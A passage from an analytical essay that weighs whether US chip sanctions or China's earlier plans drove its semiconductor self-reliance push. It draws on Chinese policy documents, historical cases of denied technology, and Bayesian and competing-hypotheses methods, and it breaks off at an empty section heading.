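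These labels depend on how far we trust the evidence. Mahoney, another political scientist, notes that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is real doubt about the evidence. Nikkei Asia's account of YMTC comes from unnamed sources, and the company declined to be interviewed. Collier's 2019 addendum to his article also warns that rival explanations do not always exclude each other, so proof that China's earlier plans mattered would not show that the sanctions had no effect.

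### What changed after April 2018?

Washington barred American companies from selling to ZTE on 16 April 2018. Three days later *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, began a series on technologies that China had to import and foreigners could withhold. The series reached 35 articles by July. The Chinese phrase for these technologies, 卡脖子, means "gripping the neck", and translators render it as "chokepoint" or "stranglehold".

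Gregory Allen argues in his CSIS paper that 2018 was the turning point, and he takes the series as evidence that the government "immediately began commissioning research" into its weaknesses. The dates and bylines in *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies* suggest a more modest origin. Staff reporters wrote the articles from interviews with engineers and managers. The first was about lithography machines, and only the second, on 20 April, was about ZTE. Three days after the ban is very little time for a ministry to have commissioned anything, and the newspaper may already have had the lithography article. Only seven of the 35 technologies relate directly to chips. The others include gas turbines, steel for bearings and reagents for gene research, many of them from Japan or Europe. The newspaper used the ban as an occasion to raise a much broader worry than dependence on American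 chips.

One interviewee, Xia Gang, an engineer at an information-security institute, thought a short American ban on chip-design software would do little for Chinese suppliers, since users would find pirated copies and wait for it to end. He thought only an embargo lasting decades would make China "stand on its own feet". Another, Hu Weiwu, who worked on China's Loongson processors, said the country could have coped if the ZTE ban had come in 2023. He evidently expected Chinese chips to catch up without a push from Washington.

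Xi spoke to a national conference on cybersecurity and technology on 20 April and then toured chip and fibre-optic companies in Wuhan. He called core technologies "important instruments of the state". Officials must have planned the conference well before the ban on 16 April, although the timing makes it look like a response. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* reports that all seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee attended, and that the previous such conference was held two years and a day earlier. Xi had also talked a good deal about core technology at that earlier conference.

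Statements that mention ZTE by name are more useful. In May 2018 Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said the affair had shown that a company with advanced mobile payments still could not compete without chips and operating systems. That autumn the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured the standing committee of China's legislature. His lecture (Tan 2018, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*) mostly covers the history and prospects of AI, but Allen quotes a passage in which Tan drew the lesson from the ban that China should stop depending on imported high-end chips and basic software, to avoid "repeating this disaster".

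Li Guojie (2018), a senior computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote that the ZTE affair might become a turning point for China's scientists. He proposed sorting the country's chip imports by urgency and replacing only those that foreigners could use as a stranglehold, because he thought replacing all of them was neither possible nor necessary. He was calling for China to redirect its effort more than to increase it.

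Formal decisions came later and cluster in 2020. In May and August, the United States extended its rules to chips made abroad with American technology, which cut Huawei off from most of its supply. At the end of July, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Document No. 8. It exempted many chip companies from import duties and some from corporate tax for up to ten years. It also allowed favoured companies to import equipment "for a certain period of time", which suggests imports were meant as a stopgap. Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt, whom Allen cites, read it as offering chip projects "essentially" unlimited support. Packages in 2000 and 2011 had also given chipmakers tax breaks, so the document was a more generous version of an existing policy.

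In September 2020 Xi compared the need for technological independence with China's nuclear weapons programme of the last century. That month Bai Chunli, the head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke of turning the American "chokepoint" list into a list of research tasks, according to Wenxuecity (2020), a Chinese-language news site. The education ministry's website then published a summary of the 2018 newspaper series, translated in CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021). In October the Party's Central Committee made technological self-sufficiency "a strategic pillar of national development".

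A five-year plan was due that autumn whatever the US did, but its emphasis was not fixed. The government may have needed two years to turn its alarm over ZTE into policy. But the timing fits the Huawei rules at least as well, and Nikkei Asia dates the national priority to Huawei's listing in 2019. The documents link China's change of emphasis to the 2018 to 2020 sanctions as a group much more clearly than to any one of them.

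### What was there before?

Allen argues that the 2018 ZTE case turned chips from an economic aim into a matter of national security. Allen's later CSIS paper quotes the 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, which already lists "meeting national security needs" among the forces behind the chip industry. Nikkei Asia traces the concern to 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed that American technology companies had taken part in US government surveillance. Since security was already a reason before 2018, Allen's claim has to be that it became a higher priority.

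The vocabulary is also older than the ban. Allen writes that the phrase "key and core technologies are controlled by others" became frequent after April 2018, but CSET finds it in a national innovation strategy from 2016. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024) traces the prominence of "core technologies" to the 2006 plan, where the term meant a few fundamental technologies that China had not mastered and could not buy. American Affairs, a US policy journal, dates the turning point to 2014 and 2015, when Beijing issued its chip guidelines, set up the national chip fund and published Made in China 2025.

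Two journalists at *China Youth Daily* saw both causes at the time. On 24 April 2018, Wang and Li (2018) called the ZTE ban an alarm bell for the whole industry, and added that the state had been putting people and money into chips for years through several government funds.

China was planning the second phase of its national chip fund before the US sanctions, although its start five months after Huawei's listing makes it look like a response. At the start of March 2018, before the ZTE ban, Bloomberg reported that the fund hoped to raise up to 200 billion yuan, and it ended up with about that much. Within days of the ban, the chief engineer of the industry ministry told reporters that China was already raising money for a chip fund, according to China Radio International (2018). The sanctions may have changed what the money went to, but the amount matches the earlier plan.

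The earlier documents do not show companies following the plans. CSET concludes from the newspaper series that many Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, put their own products and profits first and bought foreign parts because they doubted the local ones. Li Guojie told *Science and Technology Daily* that the government had considered buying domestic chips to help them improve, but had "wavered". A manager at a Chinese chipmaker told Nikkei Asia that nobody used to bother with local machines that might spoil production, but that the threat of sanctions had changed this. The evidence for a break between 2018 and 2020 is therefore stronger for companies' activity than for the state's aims.

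### Huawei's chips

Huawei was an exception among companies because it had been designing its own chips for years through HiSilicon, the unit it set up in 2004. On 17 May 2019, the day after the Entity List restrictions took effect, HiSilicon's president, He Tingbo, wrote to staff that the company had long ago imagined losing access to American chips, and that the "spare tyres" it had developed in case this happened had become its main chips overnight.

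There is independent evidence of Huawei's ability to design advanced chips, which matters because He Tingbo had an obvious reason to tell worried employees that the company was prepared. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, another paper by Allen, notes that in late 2018 only Apple and Huawei were selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, and that each had designed its own. Huawei also unveiled two Ascend chips in October 2018. Designing a large processor usually takes two years or more, so it had probably begun work on them before Washington cut off ZTE, and certainly before its own listing.

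American policy may still have influenced this early start. A committee of the US House of Representatives had called Huawei and ZTE a security threat in 2012, and a company in that position might well prepare for a ban. In a list of dates, that preparation would appear before the ban and so look unrelated to it.

Even with its spare tyres, Huawei had not prepared for losing the American software it used to design its chips or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made them. Once it was on the Entity List, it replaced more American chips with its own designs, and in May 2020 Wilbur Ross, then US commerce secretary, complained of its "stepped-up efforts". US rules introduced that year also cut it off from TSMC. After that, Huawei moved from designing chips to helping build factories and machines. This order of events supports the fairly specific claim that the sanctions pushed a company that already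 designed chips into manufacturing them.

### What can be tied to October 2022?

A decision is good evidence about the 2022 controls only if the earlier plans and sanctions would not have produced it. Few decisions pass.

| Decision | Date | Tie to the 2022 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy package of more than 1 trillion yuan | Reported in December 2022, paused by January 2023 | Plausible, but Beijing shelved it |
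| Cybersecurity review of Micron | March 2023 | Strong, as retaliation |
| Chip programme centred on Huawei | March 2023 | Moderate |
| Third phase of the national chip fund | May 2024 | Weak |
| Minimum share of Chinese tools in new factories | 30% by 2021, reportedly 50% by 2025 | Weak for the rule, moderate for the increase |
| Order to replace foreign software in state companies | September 2022 | None |

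The subsidy package, which Reuters reported two months after the controls, would have been the clearest sign of extra effort. Bloomberg then reported that officials had paused it because the Covid surge was straining the state's finances. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The pause does not show that Beijing lacked the will, and a US official told Allen that Chinese chip subsidies were already more than the industry could productively absorb. But as far as is known, nobody carried out the package in that form, so anyone who cites it as China's answer to the October 2022 controls is citing only a plan.

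The third phase of the chip fund went ahead on the fund's usual five-year cycle. The authorities had also arrested several of the fund's leaders for corruption in 2022, which would have given Beijing a reason to reorganise the fund even without the controls. Linking the third phase more firmly to the controls would require a document showing that officials had planned a smaller one, or none, before October 2022.

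The procurement rules are older than their publication dates suggest. In 2021, Nikkei Asia quoted a Chinese chip executive on a "mutual understanding", not publicly written down, that at least 30% of the tools in a new production line must come from local vendors. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that the authorities were asking for 50%. The controls may explain part of the rise, but Chinese tools had also improved, and a government that wanted 30% when they were poor would want more once they were better. Beijing issued Document 79, the order to state companies, in September 2022, some weeks before the controls. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed it in March 2024, during the argument over the controls, so it could easily be mistaken for a response to them.

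Beijing's review of the American memory-chip maker Micron is more likely to have been a response to the export controls. In May 2023 the regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. China had not retaliated against an American chip company in this way after the US acted against ZTE or Huawei. Allen describes the retaliation as an effort to deter further controls. It also helped China's technological push by freeing up customers for Chinese memory makers, but only as a by-product.

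The evidence on whether the October 2022 rules led to Huawei's network of Chinese suppliers is mixed. In March 2023 the government reportedly put Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance programme. The rules had just cut the last three off from American parts and expertise, so a joint effort makes sense as a response. American Affairs reports that US toolmakers had to withdraw their American staff from SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT. But Huawei had needed a Chinese supply chain since August 2020, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker that works closely with it, was founded in 2021. SMIC had also been working since at least early 2020 on the 7-nanometre process used to make the chip in Huawei's August 2023 phone, which many people took as China's reply to the October rules.

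In April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, and Xi stressed the need for better domestic AI chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. Washington halted sales of Nvidia's H20 the same month, so the session is at least as easy to tie to that ban as to the 2022 controls.

The best remaining argument that the October 2022 controls spurred China's chip push comes from Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's CSIS article, which argues that frightened customers turned to domestic chips. Chip factories had already made a similar switch to domestic tools. An executive at Kingstone, a Chinese toolmaker, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that its capacity for the year was fully booked. Quite possibly, the sanctions of 2018 to 2020 changed the minds of companies that make chips, and the 2022 controls did the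 same for companies that only buy them.

### How far can these sources be trusted?

Chinese officials have hidden some of their intentions. Allen notes that public documents became vaguer about industrial policy after Made in China 2025 provoked a foreign backlash. The *Journal* reported that officials showed Document 79 to executives without letting them make copies. If a government keeps its most important orders secret, failing to find one is weak evidence that it does not exist. A hoop test that depends on finding the order then becomes a straw-in-the-wind test.

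Claims of censorship can be overstated too. Allen writes that Chinese state media removed "self-reliance" from the international versions of Xi's 2018 speech. Yet Xu (2018) used the word in the opening sentence of a report in *China Daily*'s global edition of 27 September, and so did China's State Council (2018) in its English report of the same tour, so any removal was not systematic. Allen also dates the speech to November, but Xi gave it in Heilongjiang in late September, two days after new American tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods. Xi visited farms as well as factories and talked about food security. Wang and Zhou took "protectionism" to mean the tariffs and did not mention ZTE in their report.

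Chinese officials and scientists have their own reasons to cite American pressure. Bai Chunli's academy, where Tan Tieniu was a senior official, would receive much of the funding for a list of research tasks. Nikkei Asia suggests that the trade war gave the government "cover for something it has long desired". One way to test this is to look for earlier requests from the same people. If they had already asked for the same thing, the ban did not give them the idea. But if officials refused the request before the ban and granted it afterwards, the ban still helped cause the spending, even if the people asking only used the ban as an argument.

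It also matters who a statement is meant to persuade. In 2023 the Chinese foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his Japanese counterpart that the blockade would "only further stimulate China's determination". He was trying to keep Japan from joining it, and would have said so whether or not it was true. Such claims also spread into ordinary commentary. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) credits American pressure since 2018 with triggering rapid growth in Chinese chip equipment and materials, but also says that growth has exceeded 20% a year since the late 2000s, well before that pressure began.

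Most Western analysts work from translations, and translators choose texts that seem important to Americans. A speech that mentions ZTE is more likely to reach them than a dull provincial plan from 2012 that commits money to the same end. This makes American actions look more central to Chinese thinking than they may have been. The translation of single words can also mislead. MERICS (2024) points out that the slogan 自立自强, usually quoted in English as "self-reliance", has a second half that means self-strengthening, and links it to Xi's wish to make other countries depend on China. A reader who sees only the first half will find a defensive policy, which is easier to explain by American sanctions. Yearly counts of phrases such as 卡脖子 ("stranglehold") in the complete run of a Chinese newspaper, starting well before 2018, would show when official concern rose better than any selection of translated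 quotations.

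## What do other countries and periods show?

Chinese documents help explain China's decisions, but they don't show how often a country that loses access to a technology goes on to build its own. Past cases of denied access can give a rough estimate. They can also suggest which conditions make a country likely to start its own programme, and which make that programme succeed.

### Which cases people remember

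Programmes that succeeded leave far more evidence than cases in which a country lost a supply and did without, so the successes are easier to cite. People who argue that denying China technology spurs it to develop its own often mention its atomic bomb of 1964, which followed the departure of Soviet advisers in 1960, and its space station, which followed a US ban on NASA working with China. They seldom mention fighter engines. Western governments stopped selling China arms in 1989, and for most of the next thirty years its air force relied on Russian engines while Chinese designers struggled to make good ones.

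Historical cases can mislead when historians write mostly about the successes, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 countries lose access to a technology. Ten build their own, 15 try and fail, and 15 never try. Historians write about nine of the successes, five of the failures and one of the countries that never tried. Someone who reads all 15 histories will conclude that denial leads to success 60% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

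Measuring the effect of denial requires comparing the true share of denied countries that built the technology with the share of similar countries that built it while keeping their supply, as China did with solar cells and electric cars. If both shares are a quarter, denial made no difference.

Supporters of export controls have their own favourite cases, such as Soviet computers, so the bias can run either way. Statistical studies are also skewed, because targets such as Iran and North Korea publish little data. Liu and colleagues note this in their study of the 2007 US rule on exports to China. Economists therefore know most about China, which has far more engineers and customers than the usual target. The research Liu and colleagues cite on other countries found worse results for the targets. Export bans hurt Russian firms after 2022, and sanctions cut North Korea's output. Russian firms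 sanctioned after 2014 did better, but only because their government subsidised them.

A fairer method would select cases in which a country was denied a technology, whatever happened afterwards. A researcher could take every item on an export-control list from, say, 1960 and follow what happened to each over the next thirty years. Until somebody does that, the famous cases are better evidence of how countries respond to denial than of how often they respond.

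### When a rival's success is enough

On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with a hydrogen bomb. Unlike an export control, this decision did not deny Moscow anything it could otherwise have bought. But historians can follow the Soviet response almost day by day because Russian archives opened after the Cold War.

Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1945, helped by spies. Goncharov, who worked at the Soviet weapons laboratory and used the Russian Presidential Archive, writes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the physicist Klaus Fuchs handed over details of an American design in March 1948. In June the Soviet government set up a second research group, which included Andrei Sakharov. Within months Sakharov had invented the "layer cake", a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, and a colleague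 had proposed a solid fuel for it. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) confirm in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that both ideas were written down by 1949.

The Soviet weapons laboratory drew up a research plan for a hydrogen bomb in June 1949, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the nuclear project, took no new decisions on it for over seven months. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, Beria's committee next discussed it within four days of Truman's announcement that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered a one-megaton bomb and set deadlines. The Soviet Union tested a smaller version in August 1953.

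The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) gives a different trigger, the first Soviet atomic test of August 1949. This is plausible because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and Beria had been preoccupied with that test. The laboratory was also recruiting more theorists in December, before Truman's announcement. But if the test had been enough, Beria could have acted in September. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian describes Beria's covering letter to Stalin, which argued that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because its enemy was going to have it. Beria had less reason to invent a motive when writing to Stalin than a minister has when speaking to foreigners.

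The atomic test probably made the Soviet crash programme possible, and Truman's announcement determined when it started. Hardly anyone would claim that the Soviet Union would otherwise never have built a hydrogen bomb. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, likewise concludes that American moves made an existing Soviet effort more urgent.

An existing program can grow a great deal when a rival's action makes it more urgent. Holloway estimates that the Soviet atomic project employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them in mining and construction. Checking only whether the project existed before Hiroshima would miss nearly all of this change.

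Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American bomb project, also tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium by keeping the world's supply in Western hands. In December 1945 he claimed to control about 90% of it. The following year the Soviet Union found large deposits in East Germany. A state can get around the denial of a raw material by finding new deposits, but it can't get around the denial of a lithography machine that way.

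The history of the hydrogen bomb is good evidence about how a government reacts to a rival, and the records are far better than any yet available for Beijing in 2018. But it is poor evidence about whether a chip industry will succeed because, unlike a chip industry, a bomb programme has only one customer, the government, which does not care about the price.

China's national AI plan of July 2017, which aimed at world leadership by 2030, may be another response to a rival's success. Many people trace it to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Others point to two White House reports on AI from October 2016, which the plan resembles in places. But China's State Council had already made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, eight months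 before the match.

AlphaGo therefore did not give Beijing the idea, though it may have made AI a higher priority, and the American reports may have influenced the wording. No one has published a document like Beria's letter that would settle the question. The case is weak evidence in an argument about chips because it involved no denial of technology.

### Was TaihuLight a reply to the processor ban?

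In 2015 the United States put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List and refused Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which had more than twice Tianhe-2's peak speed and ran on Chinese processors. CIO's *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips* noted that China had previously relied heavily on American processors.

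Work on the processor in China's TaihuLight supercomputer began before the US blocked exports of Intel's processors. insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) traces the ShenWei line back to at least 2006 and counts TaihuLight's chip as its fourth generation. According to TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93 petaflop machine*, the same designers had used the third generation in a supercomputer they installed in 2011. They could not have designed a 260-core chip, had 40,960 of them made and built the machine in the little more than a year between the export block and TaihuLight's appearance. They also worked for a different organisation from the one that had wanted Intel's processors.

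The refusal may have had more effect on what China did next. Dongarra (2016), an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, summed up the Chinese attitude since the refusal as "Anything but from the US". He listed three separate Chinese programmes and a plan for a machine roughly ten times as fast as TaihuLight, with no American chips. The Next Platform reports that in 2019 the government had three developers compete to design such machines from their own components. China had long wanted independence in this field, so the refusal at most narrowed its options, by making it risky after 2015 to combine American processors with Chinese parts as Tianhe-2 had.

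The supercomputer case looks the most like chips after 2018, with the same two countries, product and licensing system. But it leaves out the hardest part, which is supplying a mass market with limited access to foreign chipmaking machines. A state laboratory needs tens of thousands of processors rather than millions, and its scientists will rewrite their software for an unusual chip. Chinese internet companies went on buying from Intel and Nvidia. SMIC made TaihuLight's processor, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, and in 2016 SMIC could still buy most of these machines, purchases that the 2022 controls targeted.

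### Rare earths and learning to need less

China itself restricted exports of rare earths in 2010. Manufacturers use these metals in small amounts in magnets, catalysts and electronics, and China mined about 98% of them. In July it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats, and reports followed that China had stopped shipments to Japan. Prices rose by factors of 10 to 45. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

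Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries that depend heavily on rare earths with industries that do not, before and after 2010. Outside China, the dependent industries filed many more patents for using rare earths efficiently or replacing them, even after allowing for growth in all their patents. Their exports also grew faster, with an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gaining 0.35 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2018, or about 3% in total.

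Like the comparisons of sanctioned firms, this finding is a difference between groups, and the exposed industries could have gained engineers at the expense of others. Alfaro and colleagues therefore built a model of the world economy. If technology is fixed in the model, dependent industries abroad shrink and China gains. If firms can invent ways around the shortage, those industries expand and other countries avoid almost all of the loss. That result depends on how easily firms can redirect their research, which the researchers set so that the model would match the patent data.

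The denied countries were much less successful at producing rare earths themselves, and they continued to rely on China for mining and processing. Molycorp, which was reviving the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015, the year China removed its quotas. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* still ranks the supply of rare earths for magnets among the most concentrated of any critical mineral.

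For chips, this suggests that users of a denied product may adapt before anyone can replace it. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to train models on chips with slow links, much as car makers designed motors with fewer rare earths. Molycorp's failure partly supports Jensen Huang's view that renewed sales can undercut a rival's producers, but the comparison is limited because Washington let cheap Chinese supplies back in, while Beijing has kept out many of Nvidia's chips. The rare-earth study is fairly strong evidence about innovation by users, but almost no evidence about whether China can build advanced lithography machines.

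### French cotton behind Napoleon's blockade

Economists have long argued over whether shielding a young industry from imports can make it competitive. The economist Réka Juhász told Smith (2018, *Testing the infant-industry argument*) that industrial policy had coincided with spectacular growth in South Korea and Taiwan but with stagnation in Latin America. Governments usually protect an industry across the whole country at once, so it is hard to know how the industry would have done without protection.

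Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, avoided this problem by studying the Napoleonic Wars. From 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe, but smugglers brought them in, mainly through Spain and the Mediterranean. British yarn therefore became much more expensive in northern France than in the south. Juhász used shipping records to measure how much further British goods had to travel to each French region, and compared that with the number of mechanical cotton spindles there in 1803 and 1812.

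Regions that lost more of their access to British yarn installed more spindles. The gap in growth between a region at the 75th percentile of the trade shock and one at the 25th was about as large as the average region's total spindle capacity at the end of the blockade. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six in 1887.

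The economist Eli Heckscher argued in 1922 that the Napoleonic blockade produced only a "hothouse" industry. Juhász's results are evidence against this view, but not conclusive evidence. France kept tariffs on cotton after the wars, so the survival of the mills did not prove that French yarn could compete. Some of the north's gain may also have come at the south's expense. Juhász partly answers both doubts by showing that French cotton exports rose substantially after 1815. In the 2018 version of the study, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, the gains in industrial income last into the second half of the nineteenth century but no longer.

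France had begun trying to mechanise spinning well before the blockade. The Bourbon government sent industrial spies to Britain, paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders and subsidised inventors, yet in 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies to Britain's 18,000. Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, much like today's controls on chipmaking tools. French spinners had blueprints but too few people who knew how to run the machines, and cheap British yarn left them little opportunity to learn.

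The ban on machines and the flood of yarn therefore both held France back. The blockade removed only the yarn, and the northern mills grew while the ban on machines was still in force. This supports the idea that withholding tools works better when the rival can still buy the finished product. The 2022 controls withheld both tools and chips, so they gave Chinese chipmakers some of the protection that the blockade gave French spinners.

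French cotton is a useful comparison for China's mature chips and simpler tools, but a weak one for the most advanced ones. An early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and a dozen recruited British engineers could help set up a mill. An EUV machine costs far more and depends on suppliers in several countries.

### Soviet computers and a long denial

In 1950 the United States and its allies began coordinating their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Computers and chips were among its main targets until it closed in 1994. Soviet engineers were building their own computers by 1950, and in the 1960s the government founded Zelenograd, a town near Moscow, for microelectronics. Late in that decade it chose to build machines compatible with IBM's, and Soviet chip designers copied American chips. Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* that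 copying kept the Soviet Union permanently behind, because the Americans had moved on by the time each copy reached the factory.

It is much harder to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. Soviet factories earned rewards for quantity rather than quality and sold mainly to the armed forces, so they never had the mass market that pushed American and Japanese firms to cut costs. Smugglers and spies also got a good deal of equipment past the controls. Western European computer makers fell behind IBM too, even though they could buy whatever American parts they liked.

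East Germany's microelectronics programme is one of the failures that people forget. The country spent billions of marks on it in the 1980s, and in September 1988 engineers presented its leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a domestically made one-megabit memory chip. Japanese firms were already selling such chips in large numbers. East Germany never mass-produced its chip before the country ceased to exist about two years later.

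These cases show that a determined state can build a prototype and still fail to build an industry, so China's prototype EUV machine does not by itself show that China can build one. The cases are less useful for judging China's overall prospects, because its chipmakers have vast civilian markets and decades of experience working with foreign suppliers.

### Four conditions compared

| Case | Programme already under way | Market for the home-made product | Technical difficulty | Other suppliers |
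|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Yes, since 1945 | One state customer | Very high, eased by spying | None |
| Chinese supercomputers | Yes, since 2006 or earlier | Small and state-funded | High | Foreign tools still on sale |
| Rare earths outside China | Some research and mining | Large | Moderate to use less, high to produce cheaply | Very few |
| French cotton | Yes, but small | Large | Moderate | Smuggled yarn |
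| China's AI plan | Yes, since 2015 | Very large | High, but much research was public | Nothing denied |
| Soviet computers | Yes | Mostly military | Very high and rising | Smugglers |
| Chinese chips after 2018 | Yes, since 2006 or earlier | Very large | High for mature chips, extreme for the newest | Many at first, fewer since 2023 |

Every case in the table involves some earlier effort, so the table cannot show whether countries without one respond to denial. This is probably selection bias, since countries with nothing to build on are rarely written about. Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of four yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 16 ways.

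The difficulty of the technology still seems to matter a great deal, particularly when the technology keeps advancing. French spinners could catch up with a machine that was cheap and already a few decades old, while Soviet chipmakers had to match a new generation of chips every few years. China's problem resembles the French one in mature chips and the Soviet one in the newest chips. The main reason to expect China to do better than the Soviet Union is its market, because Chinese factories can sell imperfect chips in huge quantities and learn from making them.

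When a country is denied a technology, other suppliers affect its effort to build its own in two opposite ways. They make the effort less urgent by selling the country a substitute, as Russia did when it sold China fighter engines. They also provide the tools for the effort, as foreign suppliers did for SMIC when it made the processor for the TaihuLight supercomputer. When Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, they gave China a stronger reason to make its own tools and took away some of the machines it would have used to do so.

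## How should competing explanations be weighed against each other?

Spending data over time, comparisons between firms, documents and historical cases each make some explanations of China's push more plausible and others less so. To combine this evidence, an analyst needs a rule for how much each piece should count, and the standard one is Bayes' theorem.

### Bayes' rule for a single event

Take two explanations, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence E. Then

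P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

P(H₁) is how probable explanation H₁ seemed before the evidence E, and P(H₁|E) is how probable it should seem afterwards. P(E|H₁), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if H₁ were true. The likelihood ratio is P(E|H₁)/P(E|H₂). If both explanations seemed equally probable at first, and the evidence is four times as probable under H₁ as under H₂, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of H₁.

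Bayes' rule can be used on a single case such as China's. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, apply it to interviews and documents about single events. They warn against comparing an explanation with its simple denial. "The controls did not cause the push" could be true in many ways, and the same evidence may be quite probable under some of them and very improbable under others.

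Their example is a 2005 Chilean tax reform that abolished a subsidy mostly benefiting the rich. The right-wing opposition had always resisted this but now accepted it. Fairfield argues that the opposition changed its position because its presidential candidate had been complaining about inequality and the president publicly challenged it to act on the problem. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms but gave up each time because the right was opposed.

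How strongly this testimony supports Fairfield's explanation depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman judge the testimony about a thousand times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than under one that credits Chile's consensual party system, because the party system had been the same in the earlier years. They judge it only about twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under a third, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose from the reform by 2005. The third explanation could also account for a change of mind, though not for why it came in that particular year.

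### Evidence that fits every story

Intelligence analysts have a simpler method that doesn't require numbers. Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, devised it and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer thought that analysts usually pick the most likely explanation by intuition, find a lot of evidence that fits it, and stop, without noticing that most of this evidence also fits the alternatives.

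Heuer's remedy is a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst checks row by row how well each item fits each explanation and strikes out the items that fit them all. The analyst then looks down each column for evidence against that explanation. Heuer expects the best explanation to be the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.

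Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a high temperature, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness it is. He gives an invented example about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement doesn't help answer the question, because he might have said the same thing whatever he planned. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are useful evidence, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

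Here is a small version for the Chinese case, with three explanations:

- **A:** China's earlier plans alone account for the push.
- **B:** The 2018 to 2020 sanctions made the earlier plans urgent.
- **C:** The push is chiefly a response to the 2022 controls.

| Evidence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third phase of the chip fund was larger than the second | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| China's share of the world chip industry rose between 2017 and 2023 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
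| Official language about chips became more urgent in 2018 to 2020 | Against | Fits | Against |
| YMTC, in a campaign that began in 2019, ranked American parts as the riskiest | Against | Fits | Against |
| Toolmakers' research spending grew fast before 2022 and no faster afterwards | Fits | Fits | Against |

An analyst can delete the top two rows, even though people cite that kind of evidence most. If the larger chip fund had a probability of 0.7 under each of the three explanations, Bayes' rule would multiply all three prior probabilities by 0.7 and leave their relative odds unchanged.

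China's market share would have grown under A, B or C, so its growth alone does not show which is right. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission study in which the share grew by 18% over the six years, and concludes that the American bans "of course" did not slow China. But if the share would have grown by 30% without the bans, then they did slow China.

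Heuer also distinguishes unproven explanations from disproven ones. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India was about to test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer thinks the analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any sign of a test that India was trying to hide. The same question applies to secret orders from Beijing. Suppose an analyst would have a 10% chance of learning about such an order if it existed. The chance of finding nothing is then 90% if there is an order and 100% if there isn't, so an analyst who started at 50% should lower the probability of an order only to 47%.

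Heuer's method became popular after intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but there isn't much evidence that it works. Dhami and colleagues (2019) gave fifty intelligence analysts a test problem and randomly assigned half to use the method. Those analysts skipped some of its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether the method made them less likely to favour evidence for their first guess, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. Heuer promises only a better process and a record of the reasoning that others can criticise.

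### A worked example

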